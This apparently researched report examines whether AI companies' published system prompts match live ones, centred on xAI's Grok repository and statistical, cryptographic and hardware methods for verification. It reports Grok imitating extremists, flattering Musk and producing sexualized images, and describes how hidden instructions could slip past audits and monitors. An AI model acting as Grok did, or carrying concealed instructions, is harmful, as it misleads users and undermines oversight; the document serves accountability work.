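Some evidence supports xAI's account. The times it gave are consistent with each other, and the worst posts date from 8 July, when the added text was supposedly live. xAI also kept the "politically incorrect" line in the prompt for Grok 4, which it launched on 9 July. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the line still there after further changes the following week. Keeping it would have been reckless if xAI believed it had made the previous model praise Hitler.

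But the published lines probably contributed something. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about Grok's politics only about nine hours after the faulty update began, so some of the answers people complained about may well have come before it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions the Times tested. The added instructions were gone by then, so they can't explain that result. The published lines may have pushed Grok's politics to the right while the unpublished ones made it imitate extremists.

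Late updating is a poor explanation for the missing text, because if the addition was an accident, nobody at xAI would have known there was anything to publish. Willison recommended updating the repository automatically, but an automatic update that copied only the template file would also have missed the text.

The best explanation for the gap between Grok's published prompt and its live behavior is that a change made outside the published file altered the live prompt. The gap can't come from comparing different products, because the repository includes a prompt for the bot on X.

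Concealment is less likely, at least for those 16 hours, because xAI printed the text itself. xAI called the added instructions "deprecated", or retired, so they must have been in use or at least in development at some earlier point. If xAI retired them before the repository opened in May, their absence from its history doesn't suggest concealment. The more worrying possibility is that the bot was still using them in late May or June, which would mean xAI was publishing an incomplete prompt within weeks of promising transparency. The phrase "extremely skeptical" appears in both the first published files and the added text, which suggests that the two are related but doesn't show when xAI retired the rest.

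Outsiders know about the missing text because xAI disclosed it, not because someone found it by extracting the prompt. Someone who extracted the bot's prompt once a week, at a random time, would have had only about a 10% chance of extracting it during those 16 hours. A perfect comparison on 9 July would have found none of the added instructions, because xAI had deleted them.

### The changes xAI posted in mid-July

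A week after the antisemitic posts, the repository worked much as xAI had promised. Grok 4 had been searching the web for its own surname and for Musk's opinions, and xAI changed the model's prompt to stop this. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, linked to two commits (recorded sets of changes) containing the new instructions.

One instruction told Grok that its responses must come from its own analysis, not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other told it not to trust outside sources about its identity, and xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that rule. xAI would have had little reason to post such a small correction if it used the repository only for publicity, so this is fairly good evidence that it was copying in the prompt text it actually used, at least for Grok 4.

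Grok's searches for Musk's views are also a warning against inferring a hidden instruction from behavior alone. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the official prompt asked for sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't tell Grok to consider Musk's opinion. Willison's explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated his opinion as relevant. xAI gave a similar account. If that is right, Grok could have behaved this way even if the published prompt was complete.

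The second commit changed a file named "grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2". The "v8" suggests that xAI had already written seven earlier versions, less than a week after launching the model. Most of those were probably drafts from before the launch. If any were live, a reader would need every version and the dates the servers used it to tell which prompt applied to a given conversation.

### New instructions in an unchanged template

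xAI publishes templates, so a live prompt can change without any change to the public file. The copy of the May 2025 release on Volcengine includes a placeholder called "custom_instructions". Its name suggests that the server uses it for preferences a user has set, such as a language or a tone. But the template shows only where the text goes. It doesn't show what the text is or who wrote it.

Here is a made-up example with a three-line template:

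| Public template | Live prompt on Monday | Live prompt on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| You are Grok. | You are Grok. | You are Grok. |
| Give truthful answers. | Give truthful answers. | Give truthful answers. |
| Placeholder: custom_instructions | Answer in French. | Answer in French. Don't bring up complaints about the company's owner. |

By Tuesday the operator has put its own sentence into the space meant for the user's preference. GitHub shows no new commit because the template hasn't changed, and both fixed lines still appear in the live prompt exactly as published.

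Someone comparing the published prompt with the live one has to read the value that replaced each placeholder and can't just mark the difference as a variable. A date is harmless, but a sentence about the owner is an instruction that the company didn't publish. Extraction could reveal that sentence, although the server might insert it only for some users or in conversations about certain subjects.

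Conditional passages, such as the lines about memory, are less of a problem than placeholders because the public file includes their text but not the text that fills a placeholder.

There is no public evidence that xAI has used a placeholder to hide an instruction. Something similar can happen by accident, as in the July incident, when other code added text to the bot's prompt. xAI didn't say whether that text went in through a placeholder, and a server can also add text to the end of a finished prompt.

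### Grok's companions and personas

In August 2025, xAI's website exposed another set of unpublished prompts. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, they included prompts for Ani, a romantic anime character, and for a doctor and a therapist. In another, xAI told Grok to be "a crazy conspiracist" who has wild theories about everything and spends a lot of time on 4chan, a message board known for extremist content.

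These prompts came from xAI's website rather than from a model's answer, so they are unlikely to have been made up. They show that when users chose certain characters, Grok ran on instructions very different from those on GitHub. One character was meant to persuade people that a secret cabal runs the world, which a reader would not have guessed from the repository's rules about seeking the truth.

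The main explanation is that the personas were separate products from the chat assistant and the X bot, which xAI described the repository as covering. Their absence therefore didn't make that description false. The personas were still missing when the Future of Life Institute listed the repository's contents in November 2025, about three months after the exposure, so late updating doesn't explain the gap. xAI had evidently either decided not to publish them or never considered it.

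That decision could be a mild form of concealment, since a company might prefer to leave out text like the conspiracist prompt. But companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to keep a character's script private, and the exposed text doesn't show which reason applied.

### Praise for Musk in November 2025

In November 2025, the Grok bot on X began claiming that Musk was better than almost anyone at almost anything. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that the bot called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. When the reporter asked the private Grok chatbot about James, it said James had the better physique.

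The reporter checked GitHub, where xAI had updated the prompts three days earlier, on 17 November, to ban "snarky one-liners" and instruct Grok not to base its answers on beliefs that Musk, xAI or Grok itself had stated. Nothing there clearly explained the flattery. The second rule is almost the same as one xAI had added for Grok 4 in July, so the company apparently thought some version of the prompt still needed it four months later.

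Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, messages written to make a model misbehave. xAI then updated the GitHub prompt again and limited Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources, according to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*. This suggests that the flattery had a cause outside the system prompt. If Grok was drawing on old posts that praised Musk, it could have picked up their tone without being told to.

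The model may also have changed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the same day as the first GitHub update, and describes a new model with more natural dialogue. But it states that the model was available in the web and mobile apps, and doesn't mention the bot on X. Grok 4.1 can't explain the flattery if the bot hadn't received it yet, and if both products were using it, the model alone can't explain why only one of them flattered Musk.

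The difference between the two products makes a cause specific to X more likely. The bot's own prompt could be that cause, but a change in its context or model seems more likely than a concealed instruction. Nobody appears to have found an instruction to speak well of Musk, and the old posts explain the behavior well enough without one. Such an instruction would also fit the behavior, and it is the kind of line a company wouldn't publish. The absurdity of the answers doesn't rule it out, since a model can easily take a vague instruction too far.

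Late updating matters less here because xAI had posted changes to the files that same week, though there is no proof that they matched the prompts running on its servers.

### Sexualized images and the published safety rules

Around the end of 2025, users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualized images of women, and some of children. One researcher estimated from a day of posts that Grok was making more than 6,000 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

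When Belanger checked xAI's GitHub in January 2026 for *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, the company had last updated its safety rules two months earlier. Those rules barred Grok from helping users who clearly intended to create sexual material involving children. But they also required Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat the words "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that a person was underage.

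In this case the published text may explain much of the behavior. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, told Belanger that users can easily get around a rule about clear intent by disguising their intent. Grok also broke the published ban on helping with such material, though that doesn't show the ban was missing from the live prompt.

Belanger also inferred from the file's age that xAI hadn't strengthened its safeguards since the reports began, which is less certain. After July 2025, nobody could assume that a file on GitHub was current, so xAI might have changed the live prompt without posting it. It could also have added safeguards outside the prompt, such as the separate programs Georges recommended for checking requests and finished images, which wouldn't appear in a prompt file. Georges acknowledged that he didn't know how xAI controls Grok.

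Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has since cited the prompt in a lawsuit against xAI over sexualized images that Grok made of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that her claim quotes the prompt as telling the model it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI* describes the instructions as publicly posted.

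The quotation differs from one in Belanger's article, where the published rule allows "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". Both could easily be lines from the same set of rules. But the difference could matter to Asato, because her complaint is about images of a real person and the line Belanger quotes covers only fiction.

Her case partly assumes that Grok was using the instructions xAI had published. xAI could dispute that, but would have to admit that its published prompt was wrong or out of date. The lawsuit also alleges that xAI weakened earlier safety filters and moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription around 9 January. If so, Grok changed in ways the prompt files would not have shown.

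Concealment is an especially weak explanation here. The lines that did the most damage to xAI's reputation were ones it had published itself.

### When the updates stopped

The repository appears to have been last updated around December 2025, though the sources don't give an exact day. SourcePulse's tracking page, *grok-prompts*, listed the last commit as "6 months ago" at the end of May 2026, which points to late November or early December. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives December. The change that followed the Musk episode came at about the same time and may have been one of the last.

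SourcePulse also rates the project as inactive, but describes it as "actively updated". The description seems to be left over from 2025, because the only chat model it mentions is Grok 3.

These are the known dates beside the versions of Grok in use:

| Date | Repository | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First files | Grok 3 |
| Mid-July 2025 | Two sets of changes after the searches for Musk's views | Grok 4, launched on 9 July |
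| 17 November 2025 | Update to the prompts | Grok 4.1, announced the same day |
| Late November or December 2025 | Last known commit | Grok 4.1 |
| End of May 2026 | No commits for about six months | Grok 4.1 or later |
| 12 August 2026 | No known update | Grok 4.6 launched |

AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)* gives the launch date of Grok 4.6. According to Context Awesome, the asgeirtj collection of leaked prompts includes an intermediate version, Grok 4.2, and instructions for several personalities. So at that point a volunteer collection had text for a newer model than any the official inventory named.

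xAI could have kept using its Grok 4 prompt for Grok 4.1. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast in January 2026 scored 0.89 against the published one, which suggests that some of the text was still in use. xAI is much less likely to have kept the same text through Grok 4.6, given how often it changed its prompts in 2025.

Manual updating explains a delay of days or weeks, but a six-month gap is better described as xAI having stopped updating the repository. Nobody outside xAI knows whether it stopped deliberately or through neglect, but the effect on readers is much the same. Jeremy Howard had seen the risk in July 2025, when he compared the repository to the ranking algorithm that X put on GitHub. He said that code turned out to be a subset "frozen in time" and not what X was running.

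xAI did publish more prompts in July 2026, when it released the code of its coding agent. But SpaceXAI's *grok-build*, the page for that release, covers a separate product, so it doesn't tell users of the chatbot or the X bot which instructions they are getting.

### Did xAI still publish its prompts?

The Future of Life Institute and Willison seem to disagree about whether xAI publishes its prompts. In November 2025, the institute wrote that xAI regularly released the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its user-facing chat systems.

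The two statements disagree mostly because they were made five months apart. In November, xAI had just updated its files, possibly more than once that month. By April, it had apparently posted nothing for at least three and a half months. Willison didn't explain why he left xAI out. He had written about the repository several times, so he probably hadn't forgotten it. He may have stopped counting it because it was out of date, or he may not have considered xAI a major lab.

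The institute's description was too generous even in November. "Full text" was wrong for the bot during the July incident, and "across its Grok product suite" was wrong for the companions, whose prompts became public in August only because of xAI's mistake. The institute seems to have described the repository's contents without comparing them with Grok itself. Its index also dates the first unauthorized change to February 2024, a year too early.

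Willison's sentence also needs a qualification, because xAI's old prompts were still public on GitHub and useful for studying how xAI had instructed Grok in 2025. But he was closer to the truth for someone who wanted to know what Grok was running in April 2026.

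## Can a match be tested without extracting the prompt?

Outsiders can also test a published prompt by its effects. They ask the chatbot ordinary questions and check whether it answers as the published prompt says it should. They can do this even if the chatbot refuses to reveal its prompt. A decoy prompt that the model only recites on request wouldn't mislead them either, because it wouldn't shape the model's other answers.

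Such tests can confirm individual passages and detect some changes. They are much worse at showing that a company has published everything.

### Testing one instruction

The simplest test is to pick an unusual instruction from the published prompt and see whether the chatbot follows it. Willison did this in September 2026 when he asked Claude Fable 5.1 for the birthday banner and got the skateboarding axolotl from its published prompt. Claude repeated the published reply word for word, except that it changed "grinding" to "blazing" and dropped a comma. It then drew the banner and offered to add the boy's name or age.

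This is strong evidence that the passage was live, unless Fable 5.1 had learned the example in training. A tester could check for that by sending the same request through the API, where Anthropic's app prompts don't apply. If the axolotl appeared there too, the app's reply would be only weak evidence of what its prompt contained. Willison's post doesn't mention trying this.

The trial doesn't show that any other published passage was in the production prompt, since a prompt containing only the banner example could have produced the same reply. It also couldn't reveal unpublished instructions, such as the rules for ending a conversation that Claude described to Willison the same day.

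A tester can repeat the test with other passages, but few are as distinctive. Fable 5.1's prompt names three websites, including dancesafe.org, that Claude can recommend to people who ask about illegal drugs, but a model could easily recommend them from general knowledge. The prompt also instructs Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A single reply without those words would not be evidence of a match, but a tester could compare how often they appear in a few hundred replies from the app and from the API.

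A failed test is harder to interpret, because models ignore some instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a chatbot that led people through reflection exercises, and found that the parts of its prompt it followed were the ones that were easy to check. The paper recommends replacing vague rules like "do not be overly agreeable" with rules that people can check by counting, such as at most one praising phrase per reply. If a chatbot repeatedly broke a rule like that, it would be better evidence that the rule was missing from its live prompt than if it broke a vague one.

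### Comparing many answers at once

A broader test compares two sets of answers statistically. Kröger and Barkett (2025) used one in *Don't Change My View* to detect system prompt changes that push a model toward an ideology. They adapted it from Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues designed to catch people using someone else's system prompt without permission.

The test has five steps.

1. Ask both sources the same questions, several times each.
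2. Turn every answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. Average each source's vectors, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both sources, deal them at random into two new groups of the original size, and calculate the similarity again.
5. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the similarity is as low as the real one.

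The result is a p-value:

p = shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one / all shuffles

If both sources have the same prompt and model, it shouldn't matter which answer came from which, so the real grouping of answers should look like any other. In this test, called a permutation test, a p-value below 0.05 leads to the conclusion that the prompts are different.

Suppose a tester asks two chatbots, A and B, four times each how a city should reduce traffic, and represents each answer as a vector of two numbers, one for how much it discusses buses and one for how much it discusses new roads. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

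| Chatbot | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1), (8, 2), (9, 2), (8, 1) | (8.5, 1.5) |
| B | (6, 4), (5, 5), (6, 5), (5, 4) | (5.5, 4.5) |

The similarity of the two averages is

(8.5 × 5.5 + 1.5 × 4.5) / (√(8.5² + 1.5²) × √(5.5² + 4.5²)) = 53.5 / 61.3 ≈ 0.87

There are 70 ways to split eight answers into four for A and four for B. Only the real grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped give a similarity as low as 0.87. All the others score at least 0.94. So p is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the tester would conclude that the chatbots differ.

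With only three answers from each chatbot, there would be 20 ways to shuffle them between the two, so p could never fall below 2/20, or 0.10, and the test would miss even an enormous difference. Asking more questions solves this because each one multiplies the number of possible shuffles. Real tests use a random sample of the shuffles because there are far too many to try them all.

### What Kröger and Barkett found

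Kröger and Barkett ran three experiments with five open-ended questions in each. Most pairs of prompts were different, and the rest were identical controls.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Pairs | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief added | GPT-4o mini | 100 | 95% |
| Religious belief added | GPT-4o | 100 | 95% |
| Religious belief added | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98% |
| Sympathy for a conspiracy theory added | GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100% |
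| Sympathy for a conspiracy theory added | GPT-4o | 100 | 99% |
| Sympathy for a conspiracy theory added | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98% |
| Published Grok 4 prompt made conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 50 | 100% |

In total, the test missed 10 of 454 changed pairs and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 identical pairs. The conspiracy result is the most impressive, because the prompts told the models not to share their beliefs and the questions were about general politics.

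But in the religion and conspiracy experiments, the starting prompt was a single sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant." Adding a sentence to a prompt that short changes it much more than adding one to a live prompt thousands of words long.

The Grok experiment used a realistic prompt, but it tested only one edit. All 37 changed pairs compared xAI's published prompt with the same version, which the researchers had edited by hand. The other 13 pairs compared a prompt with itself. The test got all 50 right, which shows that it detects that edit reliably but is weak evidence that it would detect others.

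The researchers also edited the prompt heavily. They added an instruction to favor traditional values and rewrote four others, including one to have Grok check sources against "biblical values". One of their five questions was about school prayer and religious symbols in courts. Those questions would be much less likely to detect a single added line protecting the company's owner.

Kröger and Barkett didn't test the live Grok app. Their paper describes the GitHub text as the prompt "as deployed by xAI", but someone checking a published prompt needs to find out whether that is true.

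### Comparing the app with a copy

The same method could test a published prompt directly. A tester would fill in the prompt's template variables, give it to the same model through the API, and compare this copy's answers with the app's. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses such copies as a cheap way to audit chatbots, but warns that a copy may not match the real product and that the audit may be meaningless if the auditor doesn't know the system prompt. Here the tester would be building the copy from the same prompt it is meant to check. A close match would support both the prompt and the copy, but a mismatch could come from any difference between the app and the copy.

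The closest available test suggests that mismatches are common. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*) sent questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, putting each question to the app and the API within seconds. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average.

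The researchers then added publicly circulating system prompts to five of the API models. According to the paper, the average absolute gap between app and API barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the 45 gaps listed in the paper gives smaller figures, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but the prompts still made little difference. With the prompts added, the gap between app and API remained statistically significant in 22 of the 45 comparisons.

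The average hides some large movements in both directions:

| Model and test | API alone | API with circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, avoiding social stereotypes | 97.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, not always siding with the user | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, completing everyday scenarios | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

The prompt brought Claude close to its app on one test and moved it further away on another. But the prompts made the API models about as inconsistent as the apps. When the researchers repeated a question, the API models' answers were consistent 97.2% of the time without the prompts and 95.4% with them, compared with 94.8% for the apps.

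The test used circulated texts, not officially published prompts. Wang and colleagues warn that these texts may have been incomplete or out of date, which could explain some of the gap. If they included instructions for web search, they would also have been a poor fit for apps with search turned off. A tester using Anthropic's published text might do better, but the other possible causes of a difference would remain.

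### What else could cause a difference

Before blaming the prompt, a tester has to rule out several other explanations.

| Possible cause | How the app and the copy could differ | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company runs different versions, or redirects some questions to another model | Test the model's identity separately |
| Tools | The app searches the web or uses memories | Turn these features off |
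| Hidden API instructions | The company adds its own text to API requests | Look for unexplained tokens |
| Sampling settings | Randomness or the amount of reasoning differs | Try several settings |
| Account | The company is trying out a feature on some users | Repeat the test from several accounts |
| Later processing | A filter changes or blocks some of the app's answers | Very little |

Wang and colleagues tested some of these possible causes. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference in any of eight experiments, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight. Using different accounts had no significant effect either. These results make those causes less likely, at least for the models in the study. The researchers couldn't tell whether the apps and APIs were running exactly the same version of each model, which they call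 a central limitation.

API requests can carry hidden instructions, as Willison found when GPT-5 knew the date without being told. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such text by comparing the number of tokens a provider reported with the number sent. If 40 tokens were sent and the provider reported 65, something had added 25. In a scan of 75 endpoints (particular models offered by particular providers) on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the model's official format, some because they added hidden prompts.

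This method detects hidden text without extracting it, but shows only how long the text is. The tester must also know how the model divides text into tokens and trust the provider's count. The method doesn't work on web chatbots that don't show a token count.

Even trivial hidden text can affect the result. *AgentProv* tested five models with a system message containing only a single space. The well-known test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether two sources run the same model, wrongly flagged three of the five as changed. Levin and colleagues found that typing errors in a system prompt can also produce detectable differences. A company's published prompt could therefore fail a statistical test because of a formatting difference that no user would care about.

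Researchers have developed ways to check the model without being misled by the prompt. *AgentProv* offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which one it chooses. Across five models and three hidden prompts, it raised one false alarm in 15 tests, compared with ten for the older method. However, app users often can't run this test because they can't supply their own tools.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects when one model has been substituted for another by asking obscure factual questions that a model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong in the same way. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test, with no false alarms in 16 controls. The method would be easier to use in an app, with web search turned off, because it needs only ordinary questions. If the app and the API passed this check, any remaining difference between them would be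 more likely to come from the prompt or its surroundings.

### A more forgiving test

A tester could instead ask whether the app resembles the published prompt more than it resembles an unrelated one. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, developed a test like this to find copied prompts. For each question, they measure how similar the suspect's answers are to the original's, then subtract the similarity between the original's answers and those from an unrelated prompt:

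gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

If most questions give a positive gap, the test classifies the prompt as copied. In the researchers' experiments, 25 questions were usually enough.

This test is more tolerant of small differences, but it is meant to recognize paraphrased copies, so a pass can't show that the wording is the same. A live prompt with the whole published text plus one hidden instruction about the company's owner would probably pass easily.

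A test can also fail because of an unimportant difference between the prompts. On a task with very short answers, adding one sentence asking for a formal tone cut the score of Chen and colleagues' test from 0.978 to 0.547, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An unpublished but harmless line about tone could therefore make a mostly accurate published prompt look unrelated to the live one.

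### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

When the p-value is 0.05 or higher, the method Kröger and Barkett used returns "Insufficient evidence" rather than a match. The prompts could be identical, or the tester could have asked too few questions or the wrong ones.

A tester who asked only factual questions could easily miss a major change to the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of prompt explained 43% of the variation in answers to school math problems, where models can lay out their reasoning in many ways. It explained only 1.7% on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, because a factual question tends to get the same answer whatever the prompt.

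Rare instructions are an even bigger problem. Suppose a hidden instruction affects a fraction r of the questions that a tester might ask. If the tester picks n questions at random, the chance that at least one triggers the instruction is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If an instruction affects one question in 1,000, the chance that a test of 100 questions includes at least one affected question is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to raise that chance to 95%.

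| Questions affected | Chance that 100 questions trigger it | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the apps. At that rate, 3,000 questions would take 60 hours. The calculation also assumes that the instruction could apply to the tester. If the company uses it only for certain accounts or on certain days, asking more questions from the wrong account or on the wrong day won't detect it.

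A test can also trigger an instruction and still fail to detect it. If 3 answers in 3,000 are different, the average vector will hardly change, and the permutation test will almost certainly miss them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found a similar problem when monitoring the quality of a model's answers. When quality fell slightly in only one topic, a monitor that combined all the topics never detected the drop, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

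A tester should therefore choose sensitive subjects and analyze each one separately. If a hidden instruction about the company's owner affects one in five questions about that person, 14 such questions give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. That is far fewer than 3,000 random questions, but the tester has to guess the right subject. Someone who tests questions about the owner may never think to ask about a competitor or a lawsuit.

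### Testing every week

A company can change its live prompt at any time, so a single test soon goes out of date. But repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% threshold will wrongly report a difference in about one of every 20 runs when nothing has changed. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an ordinary test, if repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even on a stable model. Li tried a common monitoring method that repeats a 5% test whenever a new result arrives, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

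*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the two sources' answers will differ in the way earlier answers suggest. If the sources behave the same, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. Reaching 20 units therefore counts as evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level.

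Richter and colleagues tried this on models whose safety training they had undone, scoring each answer for toxic language. The test detected almost 80% of even the least altered models within 2,000 answers, with false alarms below 5%. It can also be set to ignore differences below a chosen size. That would help prevent false alarms from stray spaces and dates, but the test could then miss a hidden instruction that rarely affects answers. A test that scores only toxic language also won't detect a chatbot becoming more flattering about its owner.

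The copy can also change during repeated tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from hourly checks of 189 API endpoints over more than four months. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they couldn't share details. If the app and the copy start to differ, a tester should compare each with its own earlier answers to see which changed.

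Even then, the test won't identify the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a test meant to detect a change whether it comes from the system prompt, further training or compression of the model. But if an app's answers change while the copy's stay the same and the published prompt has no new version, a tester has a good reason to try extracting the live prompt at once. Frequent testing would matter in a case like Grok's in July 2025, when hourly testing would have given about 16 chances to detect the unpublished instructions.

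## What could a company do to prove that its published prompt is the live one?

A company could publish its prompts automatically, post fingerprints of them, use special hardware or mathematical proofs to confirm what the model received, or let auditors examine its systems. Automatic publication would be the weakest evidence, because readers would still have to trust the company about what its servers load. Special hardware or mathematical proofs could provide the strongest evidence, but no major chatbot provider appears to offer either for its system prompt.

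### Automatic publication

Automatic updates, which Willison urged xAI to adopt, would stop published files from falling months behind. The updating software should copy the prompt at the last step before it reaches the model, because other code can add text to the template, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

A company could publish the shared parts of its prompts and show each user the full prompt for their own chat. It couldn't publish every full prompt, because many contain users' memories and preferences.

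It could also show the prompt's version number beside each reply, so that users could find the matching published text without guessing from dates. Providers don't reliably show version numbers even for their models. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers and found that none gave outsiders enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system in use.

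All of this relies on the company's honesty. A company that wanted to hide an instruction could leave it out of an automatic copy as easily as a manual one.

### What a hash would fix

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a text. SHA-256, a common formula, turns any text into 64 characters, and changing a single comma gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a company that posts a prompt's hash can't later pass off a different text as the original.

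Template variables make hashes harder to use. Suppose a company publishes a one-line template in which the server fills in the date and the user's preference:

| Version | Text | Hash (made up and shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Published template | Be truthful. Today is DATE. PREFERENCE | 7c1e |
| Monday | Be truthful. Today is 30 November. Use short sentences. | a94b |
| Tuesday, as published | Be truthful. Today is 1 December. Use short sentences. | 03d8 |
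| Tuesday, with a hidden instruction | Be truthful. Today is 1 December. Use short sentences. Don't recommend our competitors. | e5f2 |

The template's hash doesn't match the hash of any finished prompt. To check Tuesday's prompt, a user has to put the right date and preference into the template and hash the result, which gives 03d8. A matching hash shows which text the company committed to, but it doesn't show that the server loaded that text. The server could load the text with the hidden instruction while the company reports 03d8, and the hashes would still match.

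For text that is already public, this adds little to an independent archive like Willison's. It would be more useful for layers that a company keeps private. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, describes a commitment made by hashing a message m together with a random value r:

c = Hash(m ‖ r)

The company publishes c now and can later reveal m and r so that anyone can recalculate c. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) says a commitment must be hiding, meaning c reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning the company can't open it to a different message. The random value r keeps m hidden, because without it anyone who guessed a one-sentence instruction could hash the guess and see whether it matched c.

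If xAI had committed to each finished prompt this way, it could have revealed the one from 7 July 2025 to show that it hadn't written its list of 11 added instructions after the scandal. Readers would still have had to trust that the bot received that prompt.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can provide evidence of what they are running through a process called remote attestation, which *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. The processor runs a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The platform hashes the program as it loads and signs a statement containing the hash, with a signature that traces back to the hardware vendor. A user's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

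Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. To show that, the company has to release source code that other people can inspect and compile into exactly the same program.

The attestation also has to cover the prompt, which many designs don't do. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hardware measures a safety filter when the system starts, and the developer's agent loads afterward. Such a system could produce a valid attestation while running any prompt.

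*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design closer to what a prompt check needs, in which the hardware signs a statement linking the model, the user's input, a fixed system prompt and the output. The statement includes a fresh number supplied by the person checking it, so the operator can't reuse an old statement. But popular chatbots don't have a fixed prompt, so the code that assembles their prompts would also have to run inside the protected area, and the company would have to publish its rules for what can fill each placeholder.

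A company might also show honest attestations to some users and run something else for others. *Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses a similar problem for models with a public log of audit results and attestations, which lets users tell whether they are reaching the audited model. A chatbot company could log the hash of each new prompt in the same way.

Commercial attestation exists, but apparently not for chatbot prompts. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, says its attestation covers components including the firmware, operating system kernel, model-serving software and graphics processors, but it doesn't list system prompts. Anthropic published a scheme in June 2025 in which a chip measures each stage of a server's startup, but called it "just a sketch", according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

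Even a full version would leave some things unproved. noze points out that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its protected processors guard against. This is a serious gap because the company under suspicion often controls the machines. The company could also change an answer after it left the protected area, unless the user's software checked the answer against the signed output. If the company's own website did that check, users would still have to trust the company.

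### A proof for each reply

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing words. After each reply, a separate program produces a zero-knowledge proof that the provider has a record of a calculation that produced the reply from the committed model and prompts. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the private information behind it.

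To save time, the system checks only a random sample of the model's calculations, but it can check the committed prompt in every proof because the prompt is short compared with the model. To show that the committed prompt is the published one, a company would also have to reveal the prompt part of the commitment.

The system is designed to catch providers that secretly save money, for example by running a cheaper model, so it can miss small edits that bias a reply. By default, a provider can replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. A company could therefore run its published prompt and then swap one critical sentence about its owner for a kinder one. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the words and calculations would make proofs roughly 6.6 times as expensive, and a one-sentence change in a long reply could still go undetected.

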